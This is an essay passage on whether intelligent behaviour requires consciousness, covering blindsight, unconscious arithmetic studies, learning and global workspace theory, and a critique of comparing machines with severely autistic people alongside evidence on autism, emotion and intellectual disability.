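Experiments can test the causal claim that some kinds of intelligent behaviour cannot in fact occur without consciousness. Signorelli (2017), in *Can Computers overcome Humans?*, applied the claim to machines and held that a computer could match human capabilities only if it were conscious. One of his reasons was that people seem to need consciousness to plan and form intentions. Patients in a vegetative state, who are awake at times but show no awareness, give no sign of doing either.

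But an injury that causes a vegetative state also destroys many other brain functions, so we can't tell which loss stopped the planning. A fairer test compares what people can do with information when they are aware of it and when they are not. Researchers have made this comparison in patients with damage to the visual part of the brain, and in healthy people shown words and numbers they don't notice.

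### Blindsight

Most of what we see depends on the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. Damage to one side of it leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field. Some of these patients can still answer questions about things they say they cannot see, an ability called blindsight. In perhaps the first experiments on blindsight, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues flashed lights in the blind area of a patient known as DB and asked him to guess where they were. He pointed to them quite accurately, especially when they were large. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, he could also tell an X from an O well above chance.

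Blindsight is often much weaker than that. *Lights from the Dark* describes two patients who answered two-choice questions about striped patterns, where guessing would be right half the time. In the sighted half of their visual fields, both were right on at least 96% of trials. In the blind half, one patient, SL, was right on 65.56% of trials when the stripes moved, but did no better than chance when they stayed still. The other, LF, was at chance with both. *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* reports that none of twelve patients beat chance on any of four such tasks. Many people with this kind of blindness therefore do not have blindsight at all.

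It is also uncertain whether the patients who succeed see nothing. SL had "a feeling of something appearing in the blind field" but had no idea what the pattern was. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual findings with a patient called GR, but their third experiment suggested that GR had very poor conscious vision rather than unconscious vision. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, two of eight patients reported perceiving more than 90% of the targets in their blind fields. Some apparent blindsight may therefore be weak conscious vision that patients hesitate to call seeing.

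Blindsight matters to the causal claim mainly because patients fail to act on objects in their blind area when nobody asks them to guess. Owen Flanagan, who named conscious inessentialism, gave the example that a thirsty person who sees a drinking fountain will go and drink, but a thirsty person with blindsight will not approach a fountain in the blind area unless pressed. Flanagan inferred that awareness of our surroundings helps creatures like us to act on them.

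The contrast isn't absolute. *Unconscious knowledge* notes that people with blindsight may reach for unseen objects with a suitable grip, and may walk around obstacles in a room without being given a task. They can use unseen information to guide a movement they are already making, but the fountain example also requires treating that information as a reason to start a new action.

Ned Block objected that the example cannot show what experience does, because the patient lacks both visual experience of the fountain and access consciousness, meaning that they cannot use the information that it is there to reason or decide. Block imagined a person with "superblindsight" who has learned to prompt their own guesses, so that the thought "there is a fountain on my left" comes to mind without any visual experience. That person could decide to go and drink. Block knew of no real case, but if one is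 possible, the lack of access explains why the ordinary blindsight patient does not act, and we have no reason to blame the missing experience.

### Arithmetic on unseen numbers

Researchers can also show healthy people things they don't consciously see. In a typical experiment, a digit appears too briefly to notice, and the person then says whether a visible number is larger or smaller than 5. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* recounts that people answer faster if the hidden digit falls on the same side of 5 as the visible number, even when one is a numeral and the other a written word. The brain therefore registers what a single unseen number means. Whether it can reason with several unseen numbers is much more controversial.

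Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) reported in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* that people can do sums they are not aware of seeing. They showed a sum such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" to one eye for up to two seconds while flashing colourful shapes at the other eye. The shapes dominate what a person sees, so the sum usually goes unnoticed. A visible number then appeared, and the person read it aloud. People classed as unaware of the sums read the number about 15 milliseconds faster when it was the correct answer, which suggested that they had already worked it out.

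This happened with subtraction but not with addition, although addition is easier. The researchers wondered whether the answers to the additions had faded before the number appeared, but shorter displays gave the same pattern. They found an effect of addition only after simplifying the sums and changing the task. People then judged visible equations such as "9 + 6 = 15", and made errors on 3.2% of them after a hidden sum with the same answer and on 4.4% otherwise.

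The weak point is how the researchers decided who was unaware. After the main experiment, they showed the 42 participants the sums again in the same way and asked whether the first digit was odd or even. Of the 42, 34 were right more than half the time. The researchers then excluded 25 people, 21 because they scored too well for luck to explain and four because they said they had seen the sums. They based their conclusion on the other 17.

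Shanks (2017) argued in *Regressive research* that this procedure can produce the effect by itself. If a teacher picks out the pupils with the lowest marks on a short quiz, some of them will have known more but had bad luck, so the group will do better on the next quiz. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Likewise, some people who scored near chance on the awareness test had probably noticed more of the sums than their scores suggest. Shanks simulated 200 participants in whom a single source of information determined both the awareness score and the speed advantage, so no one could have the advantage without awareness. Those whom the researchers' method would have classed as unaware still had an average advantage of 10.9 milliseconds.

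Shanks established that the original result would be unsurprising even if unconscious arithmetic never happened, but the simulation doesn't prove that nobody solved the sums unconsciously. In the real data, the advantage was slightly larger in the "unaware" group than in the whole sample. Regression to the mean predicts that it should be smaller, though the difference could easily be chance.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have not settled the matter. A team led by Andrew Karpinski tested 94 people and reported in 2016 that they could add unconsciously but not subtract, the reverse of the original result. According to Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017), Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann asked for the data and noticed a problem, which turned out to be a mistake in how Karpinski had calculated the average response times. After correcting it, his team found neither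 effect and retracted the paper. Moors and Hesselmann also reanalysed the data from the original experiment and found the evidence much weaker than it had seemed.

Karpinski, Briggs and Yale then published a revised version of the retracted study, *A direct replication* (2019), which again reported on 94 people and now found a weak effect for subtraction. FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as the only replication and as a success. But the effect has appeared for addition, then for neither operation, and then for subtraction, so it depends heavily on how the researchers analyse the data.

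Also in 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller made an even more surprising claim, that people could follow an unseen instruction to add two unseen digits. This would require reading the instruction, keeping it in mind, combining it with the digits and doing the sum, all without awareness. Tal and Mudrik (2024) tested the claim in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, using a method that reviewers had approved in advance. They adjusted the display for each person and used three times as many trials as the original study. In their first experiment, they tested 269 people and excluded more than half, including 74 who could identify the hidden material. The remaining 126 showed no sign of having followed the instruction, and a second experiment closer to the original design found no effect either.

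Tal and Mudrik also describe a 2009 study by Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene, in which people could perform one simple operation on an unseen digit but could not use the result in a second operation. Overall, the evidence suggests that people can take in the meaning of one unseen item and may retrieve a familiar fact about it, but there is no reliable evidence that they can reason about it in several steps.

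This gives some support to the causal claim, but a hidden number also produces a weaker signal in the brain than a visible one, and that signal might be too weak to reason with whether or not the person is aware of it. The participants were also conscious of the room, the screen and their task. The experiments therefore tested whether a person must be aware of a particular number to calculate with it, not whether a system with no consciousness could calculate.

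### Learning across a gap

Consciousness may be necessary for some simple kinds of learning. If a tone sounds and a puff of air hits your eye while the tone continues, you soon learn to blink when you hear the tone. You can also learn this if a second of silence separates the tone from the puff, but your brain then has to connect events that never happen together. In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire studied patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events. The patients learned the overlapping version normally but could not learn the version with a gap. According to *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation*, Clark and Squire took this as a sign that learning across the gap requires conscious knowledge of how the events are related in time. Healthy people in their study learned the version with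 a gap only if they could report that the tone predicted the puff. In later experiments, a distracting second task prevented people from learning across the gap but did not affect the simpler learning.

Other researchers have challenged this. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports two experiments modelled on Clark and Squire's and concludes that people need awareness for the overlapping version too. But *Fishnition* cites evidence that people can learn across a gap when the first signal is hidden from them, and that some vegetative patients can learn this way. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* adds reports of such learning under anaesthesia and during sleep. The vegetative patients may have had some undetected consciousness, since those who learned more were also more likely to recover. But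 anyone who relies on this explanation is using the learning as proof of consciousness, and cannot then cite these patients as evidence that such learning and consciousness occur together.

According to *Animal sentience*, awareness also seems to help people quickly reverse what they have learned, as when a signal that used to mean "safe" now means "danger", and learn which of their actions bring a reward. Neither ability is conclusive evidence of awareness on its own. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* reports that cats whose forebrains had been removed slowly learned which of two tones came before a shock, and learned the new rule when the experimenters swapped the tones.

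A single ability of this kind is therefore weak evidence that an animal is conscious. Honeybees can connect smells across a gap in time, but they may do it without the awareness that people seem to need. Several such abilities together would be better evidence. The idea behind this is that conscious perception makes a cluster of abilities easier, which *The search for invertebrate consciousness* calls the facilitation hypothesis. The most extreme alternative is that conscious perception has no effect on thinking, but anyone who holds this view has to explain why we can report what we perceive consciously and not what we perceive unconsciously. A more moderate alternative is that conscious perception helps only with accurate report.

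### Why awareness might help

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, offers an explanation of how consciousness contributes to intelligent behaviour. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work at the same time, mostly without access to one another's results. They compete to get information into a shared workspace that can hold very little at once. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all of them, and that is when we become conscious of it. Suppose you smell smoke while reading. Once the smell enters the workspace, you can remember the pan on the stove, decide to get up and warn the person in the next room. If it had stayed in the part of the brain that handles smells, it might have made you uneasy, but it could not have led you to do any of these things.

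Dehaene and colleagues developed a version of global workspace theory in which neurons with long connections link distant parts of the brain. It implies that a hidden stimulus can speed up a response but cannot control what a person does, and that chains of several steps need the workspace. The theory predicts Tal and Mudrik's null result, and an unseen instruction that worked would have counted against it. However, a null result also fits simpler explanations, such as the hidden signal being too weak.

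The theory is also most directly about access consciousness, though its supporters add that consciousness consists in this availability of information. If they are right, a machine with a suitable workspace would be conscious. Otherwise, the machine could still use its workspace to combine and use information without feeling anything. In either case, it would not need some further feeling to use the workspace.

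In their 2019 book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, the Israeli biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka looked for a kind of learning that could show when consciousness first evolved. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of the book, explains that not every kind of learning can show this, because people can learn to fear things they have not consciously perceived. Ginsburg and Jablonka chose what they call unlimited associative learning. An animal that has it can learn about a new combination of features, such as a red shape with a particular smell, even if neither feature means anything alone. It can connect that combination with a new series of actions, link events separated by time, build on what it has learned and change its behaviour when something loses its value. The learning is "unlimited" because there is no fixed list of things the animal can learn.

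Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that unlimited associative learning needs several systems to work together. The animal must bind features into one object, remember them for a while, judge how good or bad the outcome is, and distinguish what it did from what happened to it. They think that a creature with all of these abilities has at least minimal consciousness, and they find it in most vertebrates, some insects, and octopuses and their relatives. Their proposal fits the evidence that several abilities improve together with awareness. But they infer what the animal feels from what the learning requires, and a sceptic can accept their whole account of memory and evaluation and still ask why any of it has to be felt.

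### From brains to machines

If all these findings hold up, people cannot follow a new instruction, bridge a gap in time or plan flexibly without awareness. That would mean consciousness, or something that always accompanies it in brains, helps people behave intelligently. But it would not show that every intelligent system needs either one, just as the fact that Block's hydraulic computer runs on water does not show that every computer needs water.

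Very simple machines can do some of the tasks. Tal and Mudrik's participants could not follow an unseen instruction to add two digits, but a pocket calculator adds or subtracts according to the key you press. Route-finding software compares thousands of routes across a city and changes the plan when a road closes. Hardly anyone thinks either is conscious, so we have the independent reason that a counterexample needs. A person may need awareness for these tasks because a human brain has no other way to combine the instruction with the numbers.

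Signorelli could answer that calculators and route planners each do only one kind of task, whereas human intelligence also includes emotional and social abilities and the capacity to move between them. In a companion paper, *Types of Cognition and its Implications for future High-Level Cognitive Machines*, he even expected consciousness to make a machine slower and less accurate, as it seems to make people. That makes his claim harder to test with simple devices. A test would need a machine that is flexible across many fields and that we have good reason to think is not conscious. Current language models are much more flexible than a calculator, but experts disagree about whether they are conscious, so supporters of the causal claim need not accept them as counterexamples.

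### Whether greater intelligence makes consciousness likelier

In September 2026 Chandaria and colleagues argued that this difficulty may grow as machines improve. They accept that consciousness and intelligence are independent in principle, since intelligence concerns what a system does and consciousness concerns what it is like to be that system. But they note that the animals we are most confident are conscious, such as mammals and birds, are also among the most flexible, and they suggest this is not a coincidence.

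One argument is that to cope with unfamiliar problems, a system has to notice that a problem is unfamiliar, decide which of its abilities might help, check whether its approach is working and change it if not. On this view, a system that models the world and itself, and monitors its own thinking, can do this better than one that only matches patterns. Many of the same features count as signs of consciousness under scientific theories such as global workspace theory. If developers add these features to make AI systems more capable, they will also make the systems stronger candidates for consciousness, whether or not they mean to.

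Chandaria and colleagues find some support for this in studies of language models. They cite the functional emotions found in Claude and work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues on information that several parts of a model carry jointly but none carries alone. This information was concentrated in a core in the middle layers, which developed only with training. Disabling the parts responsible damaged performance more than disabling a comparable set of other parts. A similar core in the human brain breaks down under anaesthesia. Gurnee and colleagues found something like a global workspace in a current model. Its capacity is limited, and information suddenly becomes available throughout the system.

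These similarities are notable, but anaesthesia stops people from solving problems as well as from feeling. A structure that breaks down under it could support thinking, experience or both, so finding a similar structure in a capable machine does not tell us which of them the machine has. Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that scientists developed their theories of consciousness mainly by studying humans, who are both conscious and highly intelligent. Some features may be on the resulting lists because humans are intelligent, in which case intelligent machines would have those features even if they felt nothing. The argument gives good reason to think that the listed features are useful for intelligence, but much less reason to think that a machine with them is conscious.

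If the argument succeeds, it creates a problem for people who say that machines are not intelligent because they are not conscious. They often infer that machines are not conscious from the kind of thing a computer is. But if general intelligence and consciousness depend on the same organisation, every gain in a machine's general ability is also some evidence that it is conscious. They could then have to give up the premise that machines are not conscious, even if they keep the premise that intelligence requires consciousness.

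### Whether consciousness depends on being alive

Anil Seth is one of the paper's authors, though the paper states that they do not all share every view in it. His own work on biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things, gives reasons to expect that machines can be intelligent without being conscious. He thinks we tend to assume that intelligence and consciousness go together because they do in us, and because we are inclined to attribute human qualities to anything that talks.

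Seth doubts that the important thing about a brain is a program that could run equally well on other hardware. Software can move from one computer to another, but a brain's activity can't be clearly separated from its material, because a neuron's signalling is closely tied to keeping the cell alive. He also emphasises that brains evolved to regulate bodies. They constantly predict the state of the heart, the blood and the gut, and act to keep it within the limits of survival, whereas a language model has nothing it must regulate to continue existing. On his account, emotions and moods are how this bodily regulation feels from the inside, and the most basic form of consciousness is the experience of being a living body.

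Chandaria and colleagues describe how Seth applies this to their argument. A machine and an animal that face similar problems may develop similar ways of solving them, even if only the animal is conscious. The signs of consciousness that we have learned from people would then be least reliable for the most capable machines.

Seth's argument faces the same kind of doubt as the one it opposes. Every creature that we confidently call conscious is alive, and nearly all of them also learn and solve problems to some degree, so we can't tell from these examples whether consciousness depends on life, on the organisation that makes flexible behaviour possible, or on both. Regulating a body may explain why pain and hunger feel bad, but bacteria also keep themselves alive, and most people doubt that bacteria feel anything. Seth's account must therefore require something besides life, which might be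 a kind of organisation that a machine could also have.

Even if he is right, his view supports only the premise that computing systems lack consciousness. It counts against the premise that intelligence requires consciousness, because on his view a lifeless machine could solve the same problems as an animal, by similar means, without feeling anything.

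## How machines came to be compared with severely autistic people

Some writers describe a capable machine that feels nothing by comparing it with a severely autistic person. They may mean that the machine is not intelligent, that it is intelligent but lacks something else, or that it does some things very well and others very badly. Only the first claim would support the four-step argument, and writers seldom make it outright.

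### From mechanical people to autistic machines

Early comparisons likened autistic people to machines, rather than the reverse. In 1967 the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim published a case study of "Joey the Mechanical Boy", who behaved as if machines ran his body. The 1988 film *Rain Man*, in which an autistic man counts cards at a casino, popularized the image of the autistic person as a savant, someone with an outstanding skill in one area and a disability in others. Films and novels since then have often shown the autistic savant as "a kind of living computer", according to Straus (2014) in *Idiots Savants, Retarded Savants, Talented Aments, Mono-Savants, Autistic Savants, Just Plain Savants*. In *Automating autism*, Keyes (2020) cites a more recent example, a Forbes editorial that likened autistic people to self-driving cars.

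By the mid-2000s engineers were applying the comparison to machines. The description of MIT's 2006 course *Autism Theory and Technology* says that computers, "like many individuals with autism", do not naturally interpret a tone of voice or a facial expression. Rosalind Picard and her fellow teachers hoped to learn from autistic people and to build technology "that is less autistic". One of those teachers, el Kaliouby, had made a similar comparison at Cambridge. *Mind-reading machines*, which she wrote with Robinson, mentions that autistic people have difficulty working out what others think and feel, then calls existing computers "mind-blind", because a computer may wait indefinitely for someone who has left the room.

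These researchers had identified a missing skill and were trying to build it. They were not denying that autistic people or computers are intelligent. El Kaliouby and Robinson's program tracked 24 points on a person's face and used combinations of movements, such as a nod with a smile and raised eyebrows, to classify the person as interested or confused. It was right for about 90% of video clips of actors and 65% of clips of other people. The program did not have to feel interest or confusion to recognise them, so engineers could begin to correct this kind of mind-blindness in a machine without feelings.

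In *I, Robopsychologist, Part 1*, the behaviour therapist Andrea Kuszewski based her comparison on a six-year-old client she calls David. After overhearing his mother quote the line "My brain is like a computer" from a novel with an autistic hero, he began to say things like "Answer not in the database" when he didn't know something. Kuszewski believed he really did think like a computer, because he memorised questions together with lists of acceptable answers. She asked him new questions and discussed why his answers were wrong. Eventually he gave an original answer and told her his brain was not like a computer. She later joined an AI company, where she hoped to teach machines in a similar way.

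David is a poor example of performance without feeling. Kuszewski specialised in Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis that doctors then gave to autistic people without an intellectual disability or delayed speech, so David was probably not severely autistic. He also had strong emotions, and had "a complete emotional meltdown" when his memorised rules for dealing with people failed. She made his thinking more flexible by teaching him, without first having to give him feelings.

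In World of Weird Things' *will artificial intelligence need a therapist, redux*, a programmer replied in 2012 that autistic children do show emotion and seem capable of creativity. He also thought Kuszewski had misunderstood machines. Programmers can train a neural network to accept any of several good answers, and when it makes mistakes they can inspect every value inside it, which a therapist can't do with a child. In today's much larger networks, however, the values are far easier to see than to understand.

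In *Astrid AI*, Dana Blankenhorn compares AI with the severely autistic heroine of the French crime series *Astrid* to argue that AI is a tool that helps people and will not replace them. Astrid works in a library of crime records and is brilliant at connecting them, which he says makes her "something of an AI". But he describes her as "completely disabled" without her "more human, neurotypical partner", a non-autistic police commander. His comparison therefore implies that AI is intelligent but dependent on people. Astrid's dependence doesn't make her less intelligent, just as Stephen Hawking's need for constant care didn't make him less intelligent. She is also fictional, so her scriptwriters decided what she could and couldn't do.

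Blankenhorn also calls the AI industry autistic, and tells it to stop playing "childish, autistic, win-lose games". Here he uses the word only as an insult. One of his readers warned him that many autistic people would be "deeply offended".

David Pearce comes closest to using the comparison to deny that machines are intelligent. *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (Pearce, 2020) contrasts the ability to understand other minds with the "mind-blind, 'autistic' rationality" that IQ tests measure. Here "autistic" describes a real but incomplete kind of intelligence. Pearce later argues that we know what matters through pleasure and pain, and that a system unable to tell what matters could have no "(super)intelligence, merely savantism and tool AI", where savantism means skill without intelligence. But human savants feel pleasure and pain, so by Pearce's own test they have what the machine lacks,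 and they can't illustrate what a mind would be like without it.

Susan Greenfield's known arguments do not depend on the comparison, and Awret does not mention autism when summarizing her commentary on Chalmers, though she might seem another likely source because she holds that understanding depends on consciousness.

Pearce uses savants to illustrate what machines lack, but *The autistic computer* (2012), a post on the blog The Grand Locus, uses them as an example of something machines had yet to learn to do. The blogger had seen no reason to think that a brain could do anything a computer couldn't, until the example of savants suggested otherwise. Some savants seem to solve a problem by turning it into a different one and then converting the answer back. The blogger proposed a "Tammet test" for machines, apparently named after Daniel Tammet, an autistic British man who recited 22,514 digits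 of pi from memory and who experiences numbers as shapes and colours.

### The comparison as an argument

None of these writers sets out a full argument from severe autism to the conclusion that machines are not intelligent. Such an argument would go like this:

1. A severely autistic person can perform some tasks very well but has no feeling or awareness.
2. That person is not intelligent, because they have no feeling or awareness.
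3. A computing system can also perform some tasks very well and has no feeling or awareness.
4. Therefore a computing system is not intelligent.

An argument by analogy works only if the two cases share the feature that explains the result. If a ladder broke because it had a cracked rung, another ladder with a cracked rung will probably break too, but another ladder of the same colour may be safe. The argument about machines therefore works only if the autistic person lacks feeling and is unintelligent for that reason. A diagnosis of autism does not establish that a person lacks feeling.

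Suppose the person is intelligent. If they really felt nothing, they would be an example of intelligence without feeling, and the comparison would refute the claim it was meant to support. If they do have feelings, we can't learn from them what a machine without feelings would lack.

Now suppose the person is not intelligent. Missing emotion may not be the reason, and there is often a more obvious one. If the person has an intellectual disability, their limits in reasoning would explain why a speaker calls them unintelligent, whatever they feel. That explanation would not apply to a machine that reasons well.

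To find out whether emotion makes the difference, we would have to compare people who reason equally well but differ in how much they feel. The patient EVR is closer to such a case than any of the autistic people in these comparisons, because he kept his high IQ after losing much of his emotional response. Even so, people can reasonably disagree about how much intelligence he lost.

Sometimes we don't know how intelligent a severely autistic person is, because someone who doesn't speak may understand much more than they can show. If a conclusion about machines depends on a judgement of that person's intelligence, it can't be more certain than the judgement.

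The second premise also assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Only people who already believe that intelligence requires feeling will accept that someone is unintelligent because they lack feeling, and those people do not need the comparison. The comparison is likely to persuade only people who already find it obvious that someone with severe autism has no real understanding.

### Objections from disability scholars and autistic writers

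Os Keyes, a disabled researcher at the University of Washington, has examined how people in AI spread that belief. Keyes analysed papers, press releases and news coverage about software for diagnosing autism and about Daivergent, a company that employs autistic people to label data for machine learning. Keyes found that both sets of texts portrayed autistic people as "fundamentally lacking in the ability to know and understand", and therefore as lacking agency and personhood. Readers who believe this of autistic people, and who also believe that machines understand nothing, will easily accept a comparison between the two.

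Keyes argues that the usual fairness checks would miss this harm. They test whether a system gives worse results to some groups than to others, but a description can damage people's standing even if the system treats everyone alike. The damage is also hard to correct, because much of AI ethics relies on people telling developers how they have been harmed, and developers are unlikely to listen to people they believe cannot understand. Keyes studied one area of research and one company, which is too little to establish how AI researchers in general think about autism, but enough to show that the picture appears in serious technical work as well as in films.

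Psychologists have described autistic people in similar ways. In 2019 Sophie Vivian, who had a doctorate in ethics and was studying neuroscience at King's College London, wrote the college an open letter about her course. A lecturer had taught that awareness of minds has several levels, beginning with not knowing that one exists, and that only the fifth "makes us human". Students also learned that autistic people have difficulty at the third level, knowing that other people have different thoughts. Vivian pointed out that this implied autistic people were less than human.

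In his 2002 book *The Blank Slate*, Steven Pinker wrote that "together with robots and chimpanzees", people with autism remind us that cultural learning depends on the innate equipment of "neurologically normal people". The American psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher objected to descriptions of this kind in a 2007 column called *On Not Being Human*. In 2005, she and Jennifer Frymiare had questioned the tests that psychologists use to show that autistic people cannot understand other minds. Many of these tests use complicated sentences, so a child who can imagine what someone else is thinking may still fail because of the language.

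Pinker could reply that he compared autistic people with robots in only one respect, learning from a culture. Such a comparison need not deny anyone's humanity, just as it is harmless to point out that people and robots both have weight. But many autistic people plainly do learn from their culture. David, for example, picked up a phrase from a novel through his mother and adapted it for moments when he didn't know an answer.

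Vivian's main concern was that people who regard others as less than human find it easier to mistreat them. The psychologist Ivar Lovaas, who pioneered a widely used behavioural treatment for autism, said in a 1974 interview that autistic children "are not people in the psychological sense". In the same interview he described hitting a girl who had been hurting herself and telling her he would kill her if she did it again. An offensive comparison can still be accurate, so this history doesn't prove the comparison with machines is false, but it gives people a strong reason to check the evidence before using it.

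### Whether savants have skill without intelligence

In 1870 the French physician Édouard Séguin wrote of the "idiot savant", a person with "the useless protrusion of a single faculty" who was otherwise incapable. On this traditional view, the skill is remarkable because the person has so little general intelligence. The music scholar Joseph Straus wants to abandon the category and all its later names. He argues that most people with the label are autistic, and that their skills come from being autistic rather than appearing in spite of it, because autistic people tend to pursue special interests intensely. He thinks people use the word "savant" when the interest happens to be one that others value, such as music, and the person becomes very good at it.

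Straus supports this with the lives of ten musicians. Thomas Wiggins, a blind pianist born into slavery in Georgia in 1849, could play several thousand works from memory. He had excellent teachers and practised hard, but reports at the time stressed that he had never had a lesson, and his managers profited by exaggerating both his disability and his gifts. The category also assumes low general ability, yet another pianist, known in the research as TR, had an IQ of 105, slightly above average.

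A 1985 study by the psychologists John Sloboda, Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor tested the image of the living computer more directly. Its subject, Noel Patterson, was 19, did not speak and scored low on intelligence tests, but he could play back music he had only just heard. The psychologists gave him a fairly conventional piece by Grieg and a more modern one by Bartók, and he remembered the Grieg much better. A tape recorder would have reproduced both equally well, so he was probably relying on his knowledge of how such music usually goes.

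The comparison with a machine depends on examples of skill without understanding, and Patterson and Wiggins are poor ones because they had learned how music works and used what they knew. Their cases don't establish that every savant has high general intelligence. Straus's claim that most autistic people have a special skill is also less impressive than it sounds, because he includes modest skills such as making lists.

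### Whether the comparison describes only a profile of abilities

Someone who makes the comparison might answer that it concerns only the machine's abilities, which are very strong in some areas and very weak in others, and not feeling or humanity. They might say that "autistic savant" is a quick way to describe this profile, since most people can picture the hero of *Rain Man*. AI systems do sometimes solve very difficult problems and then fail at something a child could do.

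The MIT course used the comparison in roughly this way, to point to a skill that computers lacked. Its teachers were also aware of the difficulties, and asked students whether the goal should be to make an autistic person less autistic, and which terms they would replace now that they knew how autistic people felt about them.

But a speaker who defends the comparison in this way can no longer use it to argue that machines are not intelligent, because many intelligent people, such as novelists who struggle with arithmetic, have very uneven abilities. We also can't infer from an uneven profile whether a lack of feeling caused it, since it might equally come from what a person has practised or what a machine's developers trained it to do.

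The profile also describes current AI badly. Kuszewski had in mind a computer that rejects any question missing from its database, and el Kaliouby and Robinson described computers that ignored the user's mood. Current language models will attempt almost any question, often inventing an answer when they don't have one, and they can often detect from a message that the writer is upset. Difficulty with communication is central to the diagnosis of autism, but fluent conversation is one of the things language models do best. Many severely autistic people find conversation extremely difficult or do not speak, and most do not have a savant's skill.

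People can describe a machine's strengths and weaknesses directly. "This system is excellent at algebra but poor at judging what a customer wants" is more informative than "this system is like an autistic savant", and it makes no claim about autistic people. If the speaker feels that the plainer sentence leaves something out, it may be the suggestion that the machine has no inner life, which is a claim about more than its abilities.

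## What is known about feeling and ability in severe autism

Anyone who uses a severely autistic person to illustrate an unfeeling machine assumes that the person lacks feeling, awareness or intelligence. These are factual claims, and the evidence differs for each. The evidence is most limited for severely autistic people, because researchers have mostly studied autistic people who can talk and fill in questionnaires.

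### How common intellectual disability is

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses health and school records to count autistic children in selected areas. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) report in *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children* that 1 in 31 eight-year-olds in 16 areas met the CDC's definition of autism in 2022. Of the autistic children whose records contained information on cognitive ability, 39.6% had an intellectual disability.

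That figure covers only the 5,292 of 8,613 autistic children (about 61%) whose records had this information. If none of the others had an intellectual disability, the true share would be 24%, and if all of them did, it would be 63%. The CDC also counted an IQ score of 70 or below as intellectual disability without checking for limits in everyday functioning, so it may have included some children who don't meet the full definition.

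The share of autistic children with a low IQ fell between 2000 and 2016, as doctors came to diagnose autism in people with milder difficulties. *Trends Over Time in the Prevalence of Autism* (Furnier, Gangnon and Durkin, 2025) reports that about half of the autistic children with a recorded IQ scored 70 or below in 2000, compared with a third in 2016. Over the same period, autism with mild or no significant difficulties in everyday skills rose from 5.1 to 17.6 per thousand children, while autism with moderate to profound difficulties fell slightly, from 1.5 to 1.2. The higher figure for 2022 does not necessarily mean that the trend has reversed, because the areas covered and the counting methods had changed.

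*Exploring the clinical features of minimally verbal autistic children* reports that 25–30% of autistic children still have little or no functional speech after the age of five.

### The dispute over "profound autism"

In 2021 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed the label "profound autism" for people who need an adult at hand day and night. Estimates of how many autistic people fit it range from 11% to 58%, according to *Developing a consensus research definition for profound autism* (Siegel, Lord and colleagues, 2026). The best-known estimate, 26.7%, comes from CDC data and includes any autistic eight-year-old with an IQ below 50 or with little or no speech. A newer CDC study that also took everyday skills into account found a lower rate, according to The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (October 2026).

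In an Australian study, 24% of 513 autistic children met the criteria or were at risk of meeting them, according to its researchers' article in The Independent, *A new category of autism could soon be diagnosed*. That figure is similar to the older CDC one, but 91% of the children were under eight, the minimum age for the label, so most of the 24% were only "at risk".

Siegel and colleagues surveyed clinicians, researchers, relatives and autistic people to try to agree on a definition of severe autism. In the final round, 76% of 78 respondents accepted a definition under which a person needs constant adult supervision, has everyday skills well below age level, and either has an IQ below 50 or speaks only in single words and fixed phrases. No IQ cut-off had enough support by itself. The definition still relies partly on IQ, although 96% of respondents agreed that people in this group struggle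 to complete IQ tests. Only two of the 70 people who answered the first survey said they were autistic.

Judith Ursitti, who leads the Profound Autism Alliance and has a son with profound autism, argues in The Independent's *Should people with autism and very high needs have a separate diagnosis?* (2026) that there is too little research on people with constant needs, and therefore too few treatments and services for them. Opponents of a separate diagnosis accept that these needs exist. Pukki, Bettin and colleagues (2022), in *Autistic Perspectives on the Future of Clinical Autism Research*, object that the label "profound autism" makes intellectual disability look like a core feature of autism, as if a person who has both were "more autistic". They prefer plain descriptions such as "autistic person with minimal language". Ari Ne'eman, a disability policy scholar, warns in the Harvard Gazette's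 *taking a fresh look at definition of autism* (2026) that a separate category could bring back the institutions and workshops paying below minimum wage that campaigners fought in the late twentieth century.

Researchers need a way to identify people whom most studies leave out, and Ursitti is right to complain about the missing research. But Pukki and colleagues' wording is better for discussing ability, because it describes what a person finds difficult.

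### Having, showing, naming and recognising emotions

Feeling an emotion, showing it, naming it and recognising it in someone else can each occur without the others. A boy at the dentist may be terrified but look calm, be unable to say what is wrong, and not notice that his mother is nervous too. Evidence that autistic people are "unemotional" often concerns only how they show, name or recognise emotions.

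Alexithymia is difficulty in naming one's own emotions. *Investigating alexithymia in autism* (Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia, 2019) combined 15 studies of 366 autistic and 348 non-autistic people. All used a questionnaire in which people rate how far they agree with statements about identifying and describing their feelings. In the nine studies that reported how many people scored above the cut-off for alexithymia, the rates averaged 49.93% among autistic participants and 4.89% among non-autistic participants. A later meta-analysis, *Emotional self-awareness in autism*, found severe alexithymia in 41.0% of 497 autistic people and 4.9% of 508 non-autistic people.

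Alexithymia is far more common in autism, but about half of the autistic people in these studies did not have it. It also seems to account for some difficulties that people attribute to autism. Kinnaird and colleagues cite studies that measured both and found that alexithymia, not autism, predicted trouble recognising emotion in faces, voices and music. Alexithymia also predicted how strongly people's brains responded to another person's pain.

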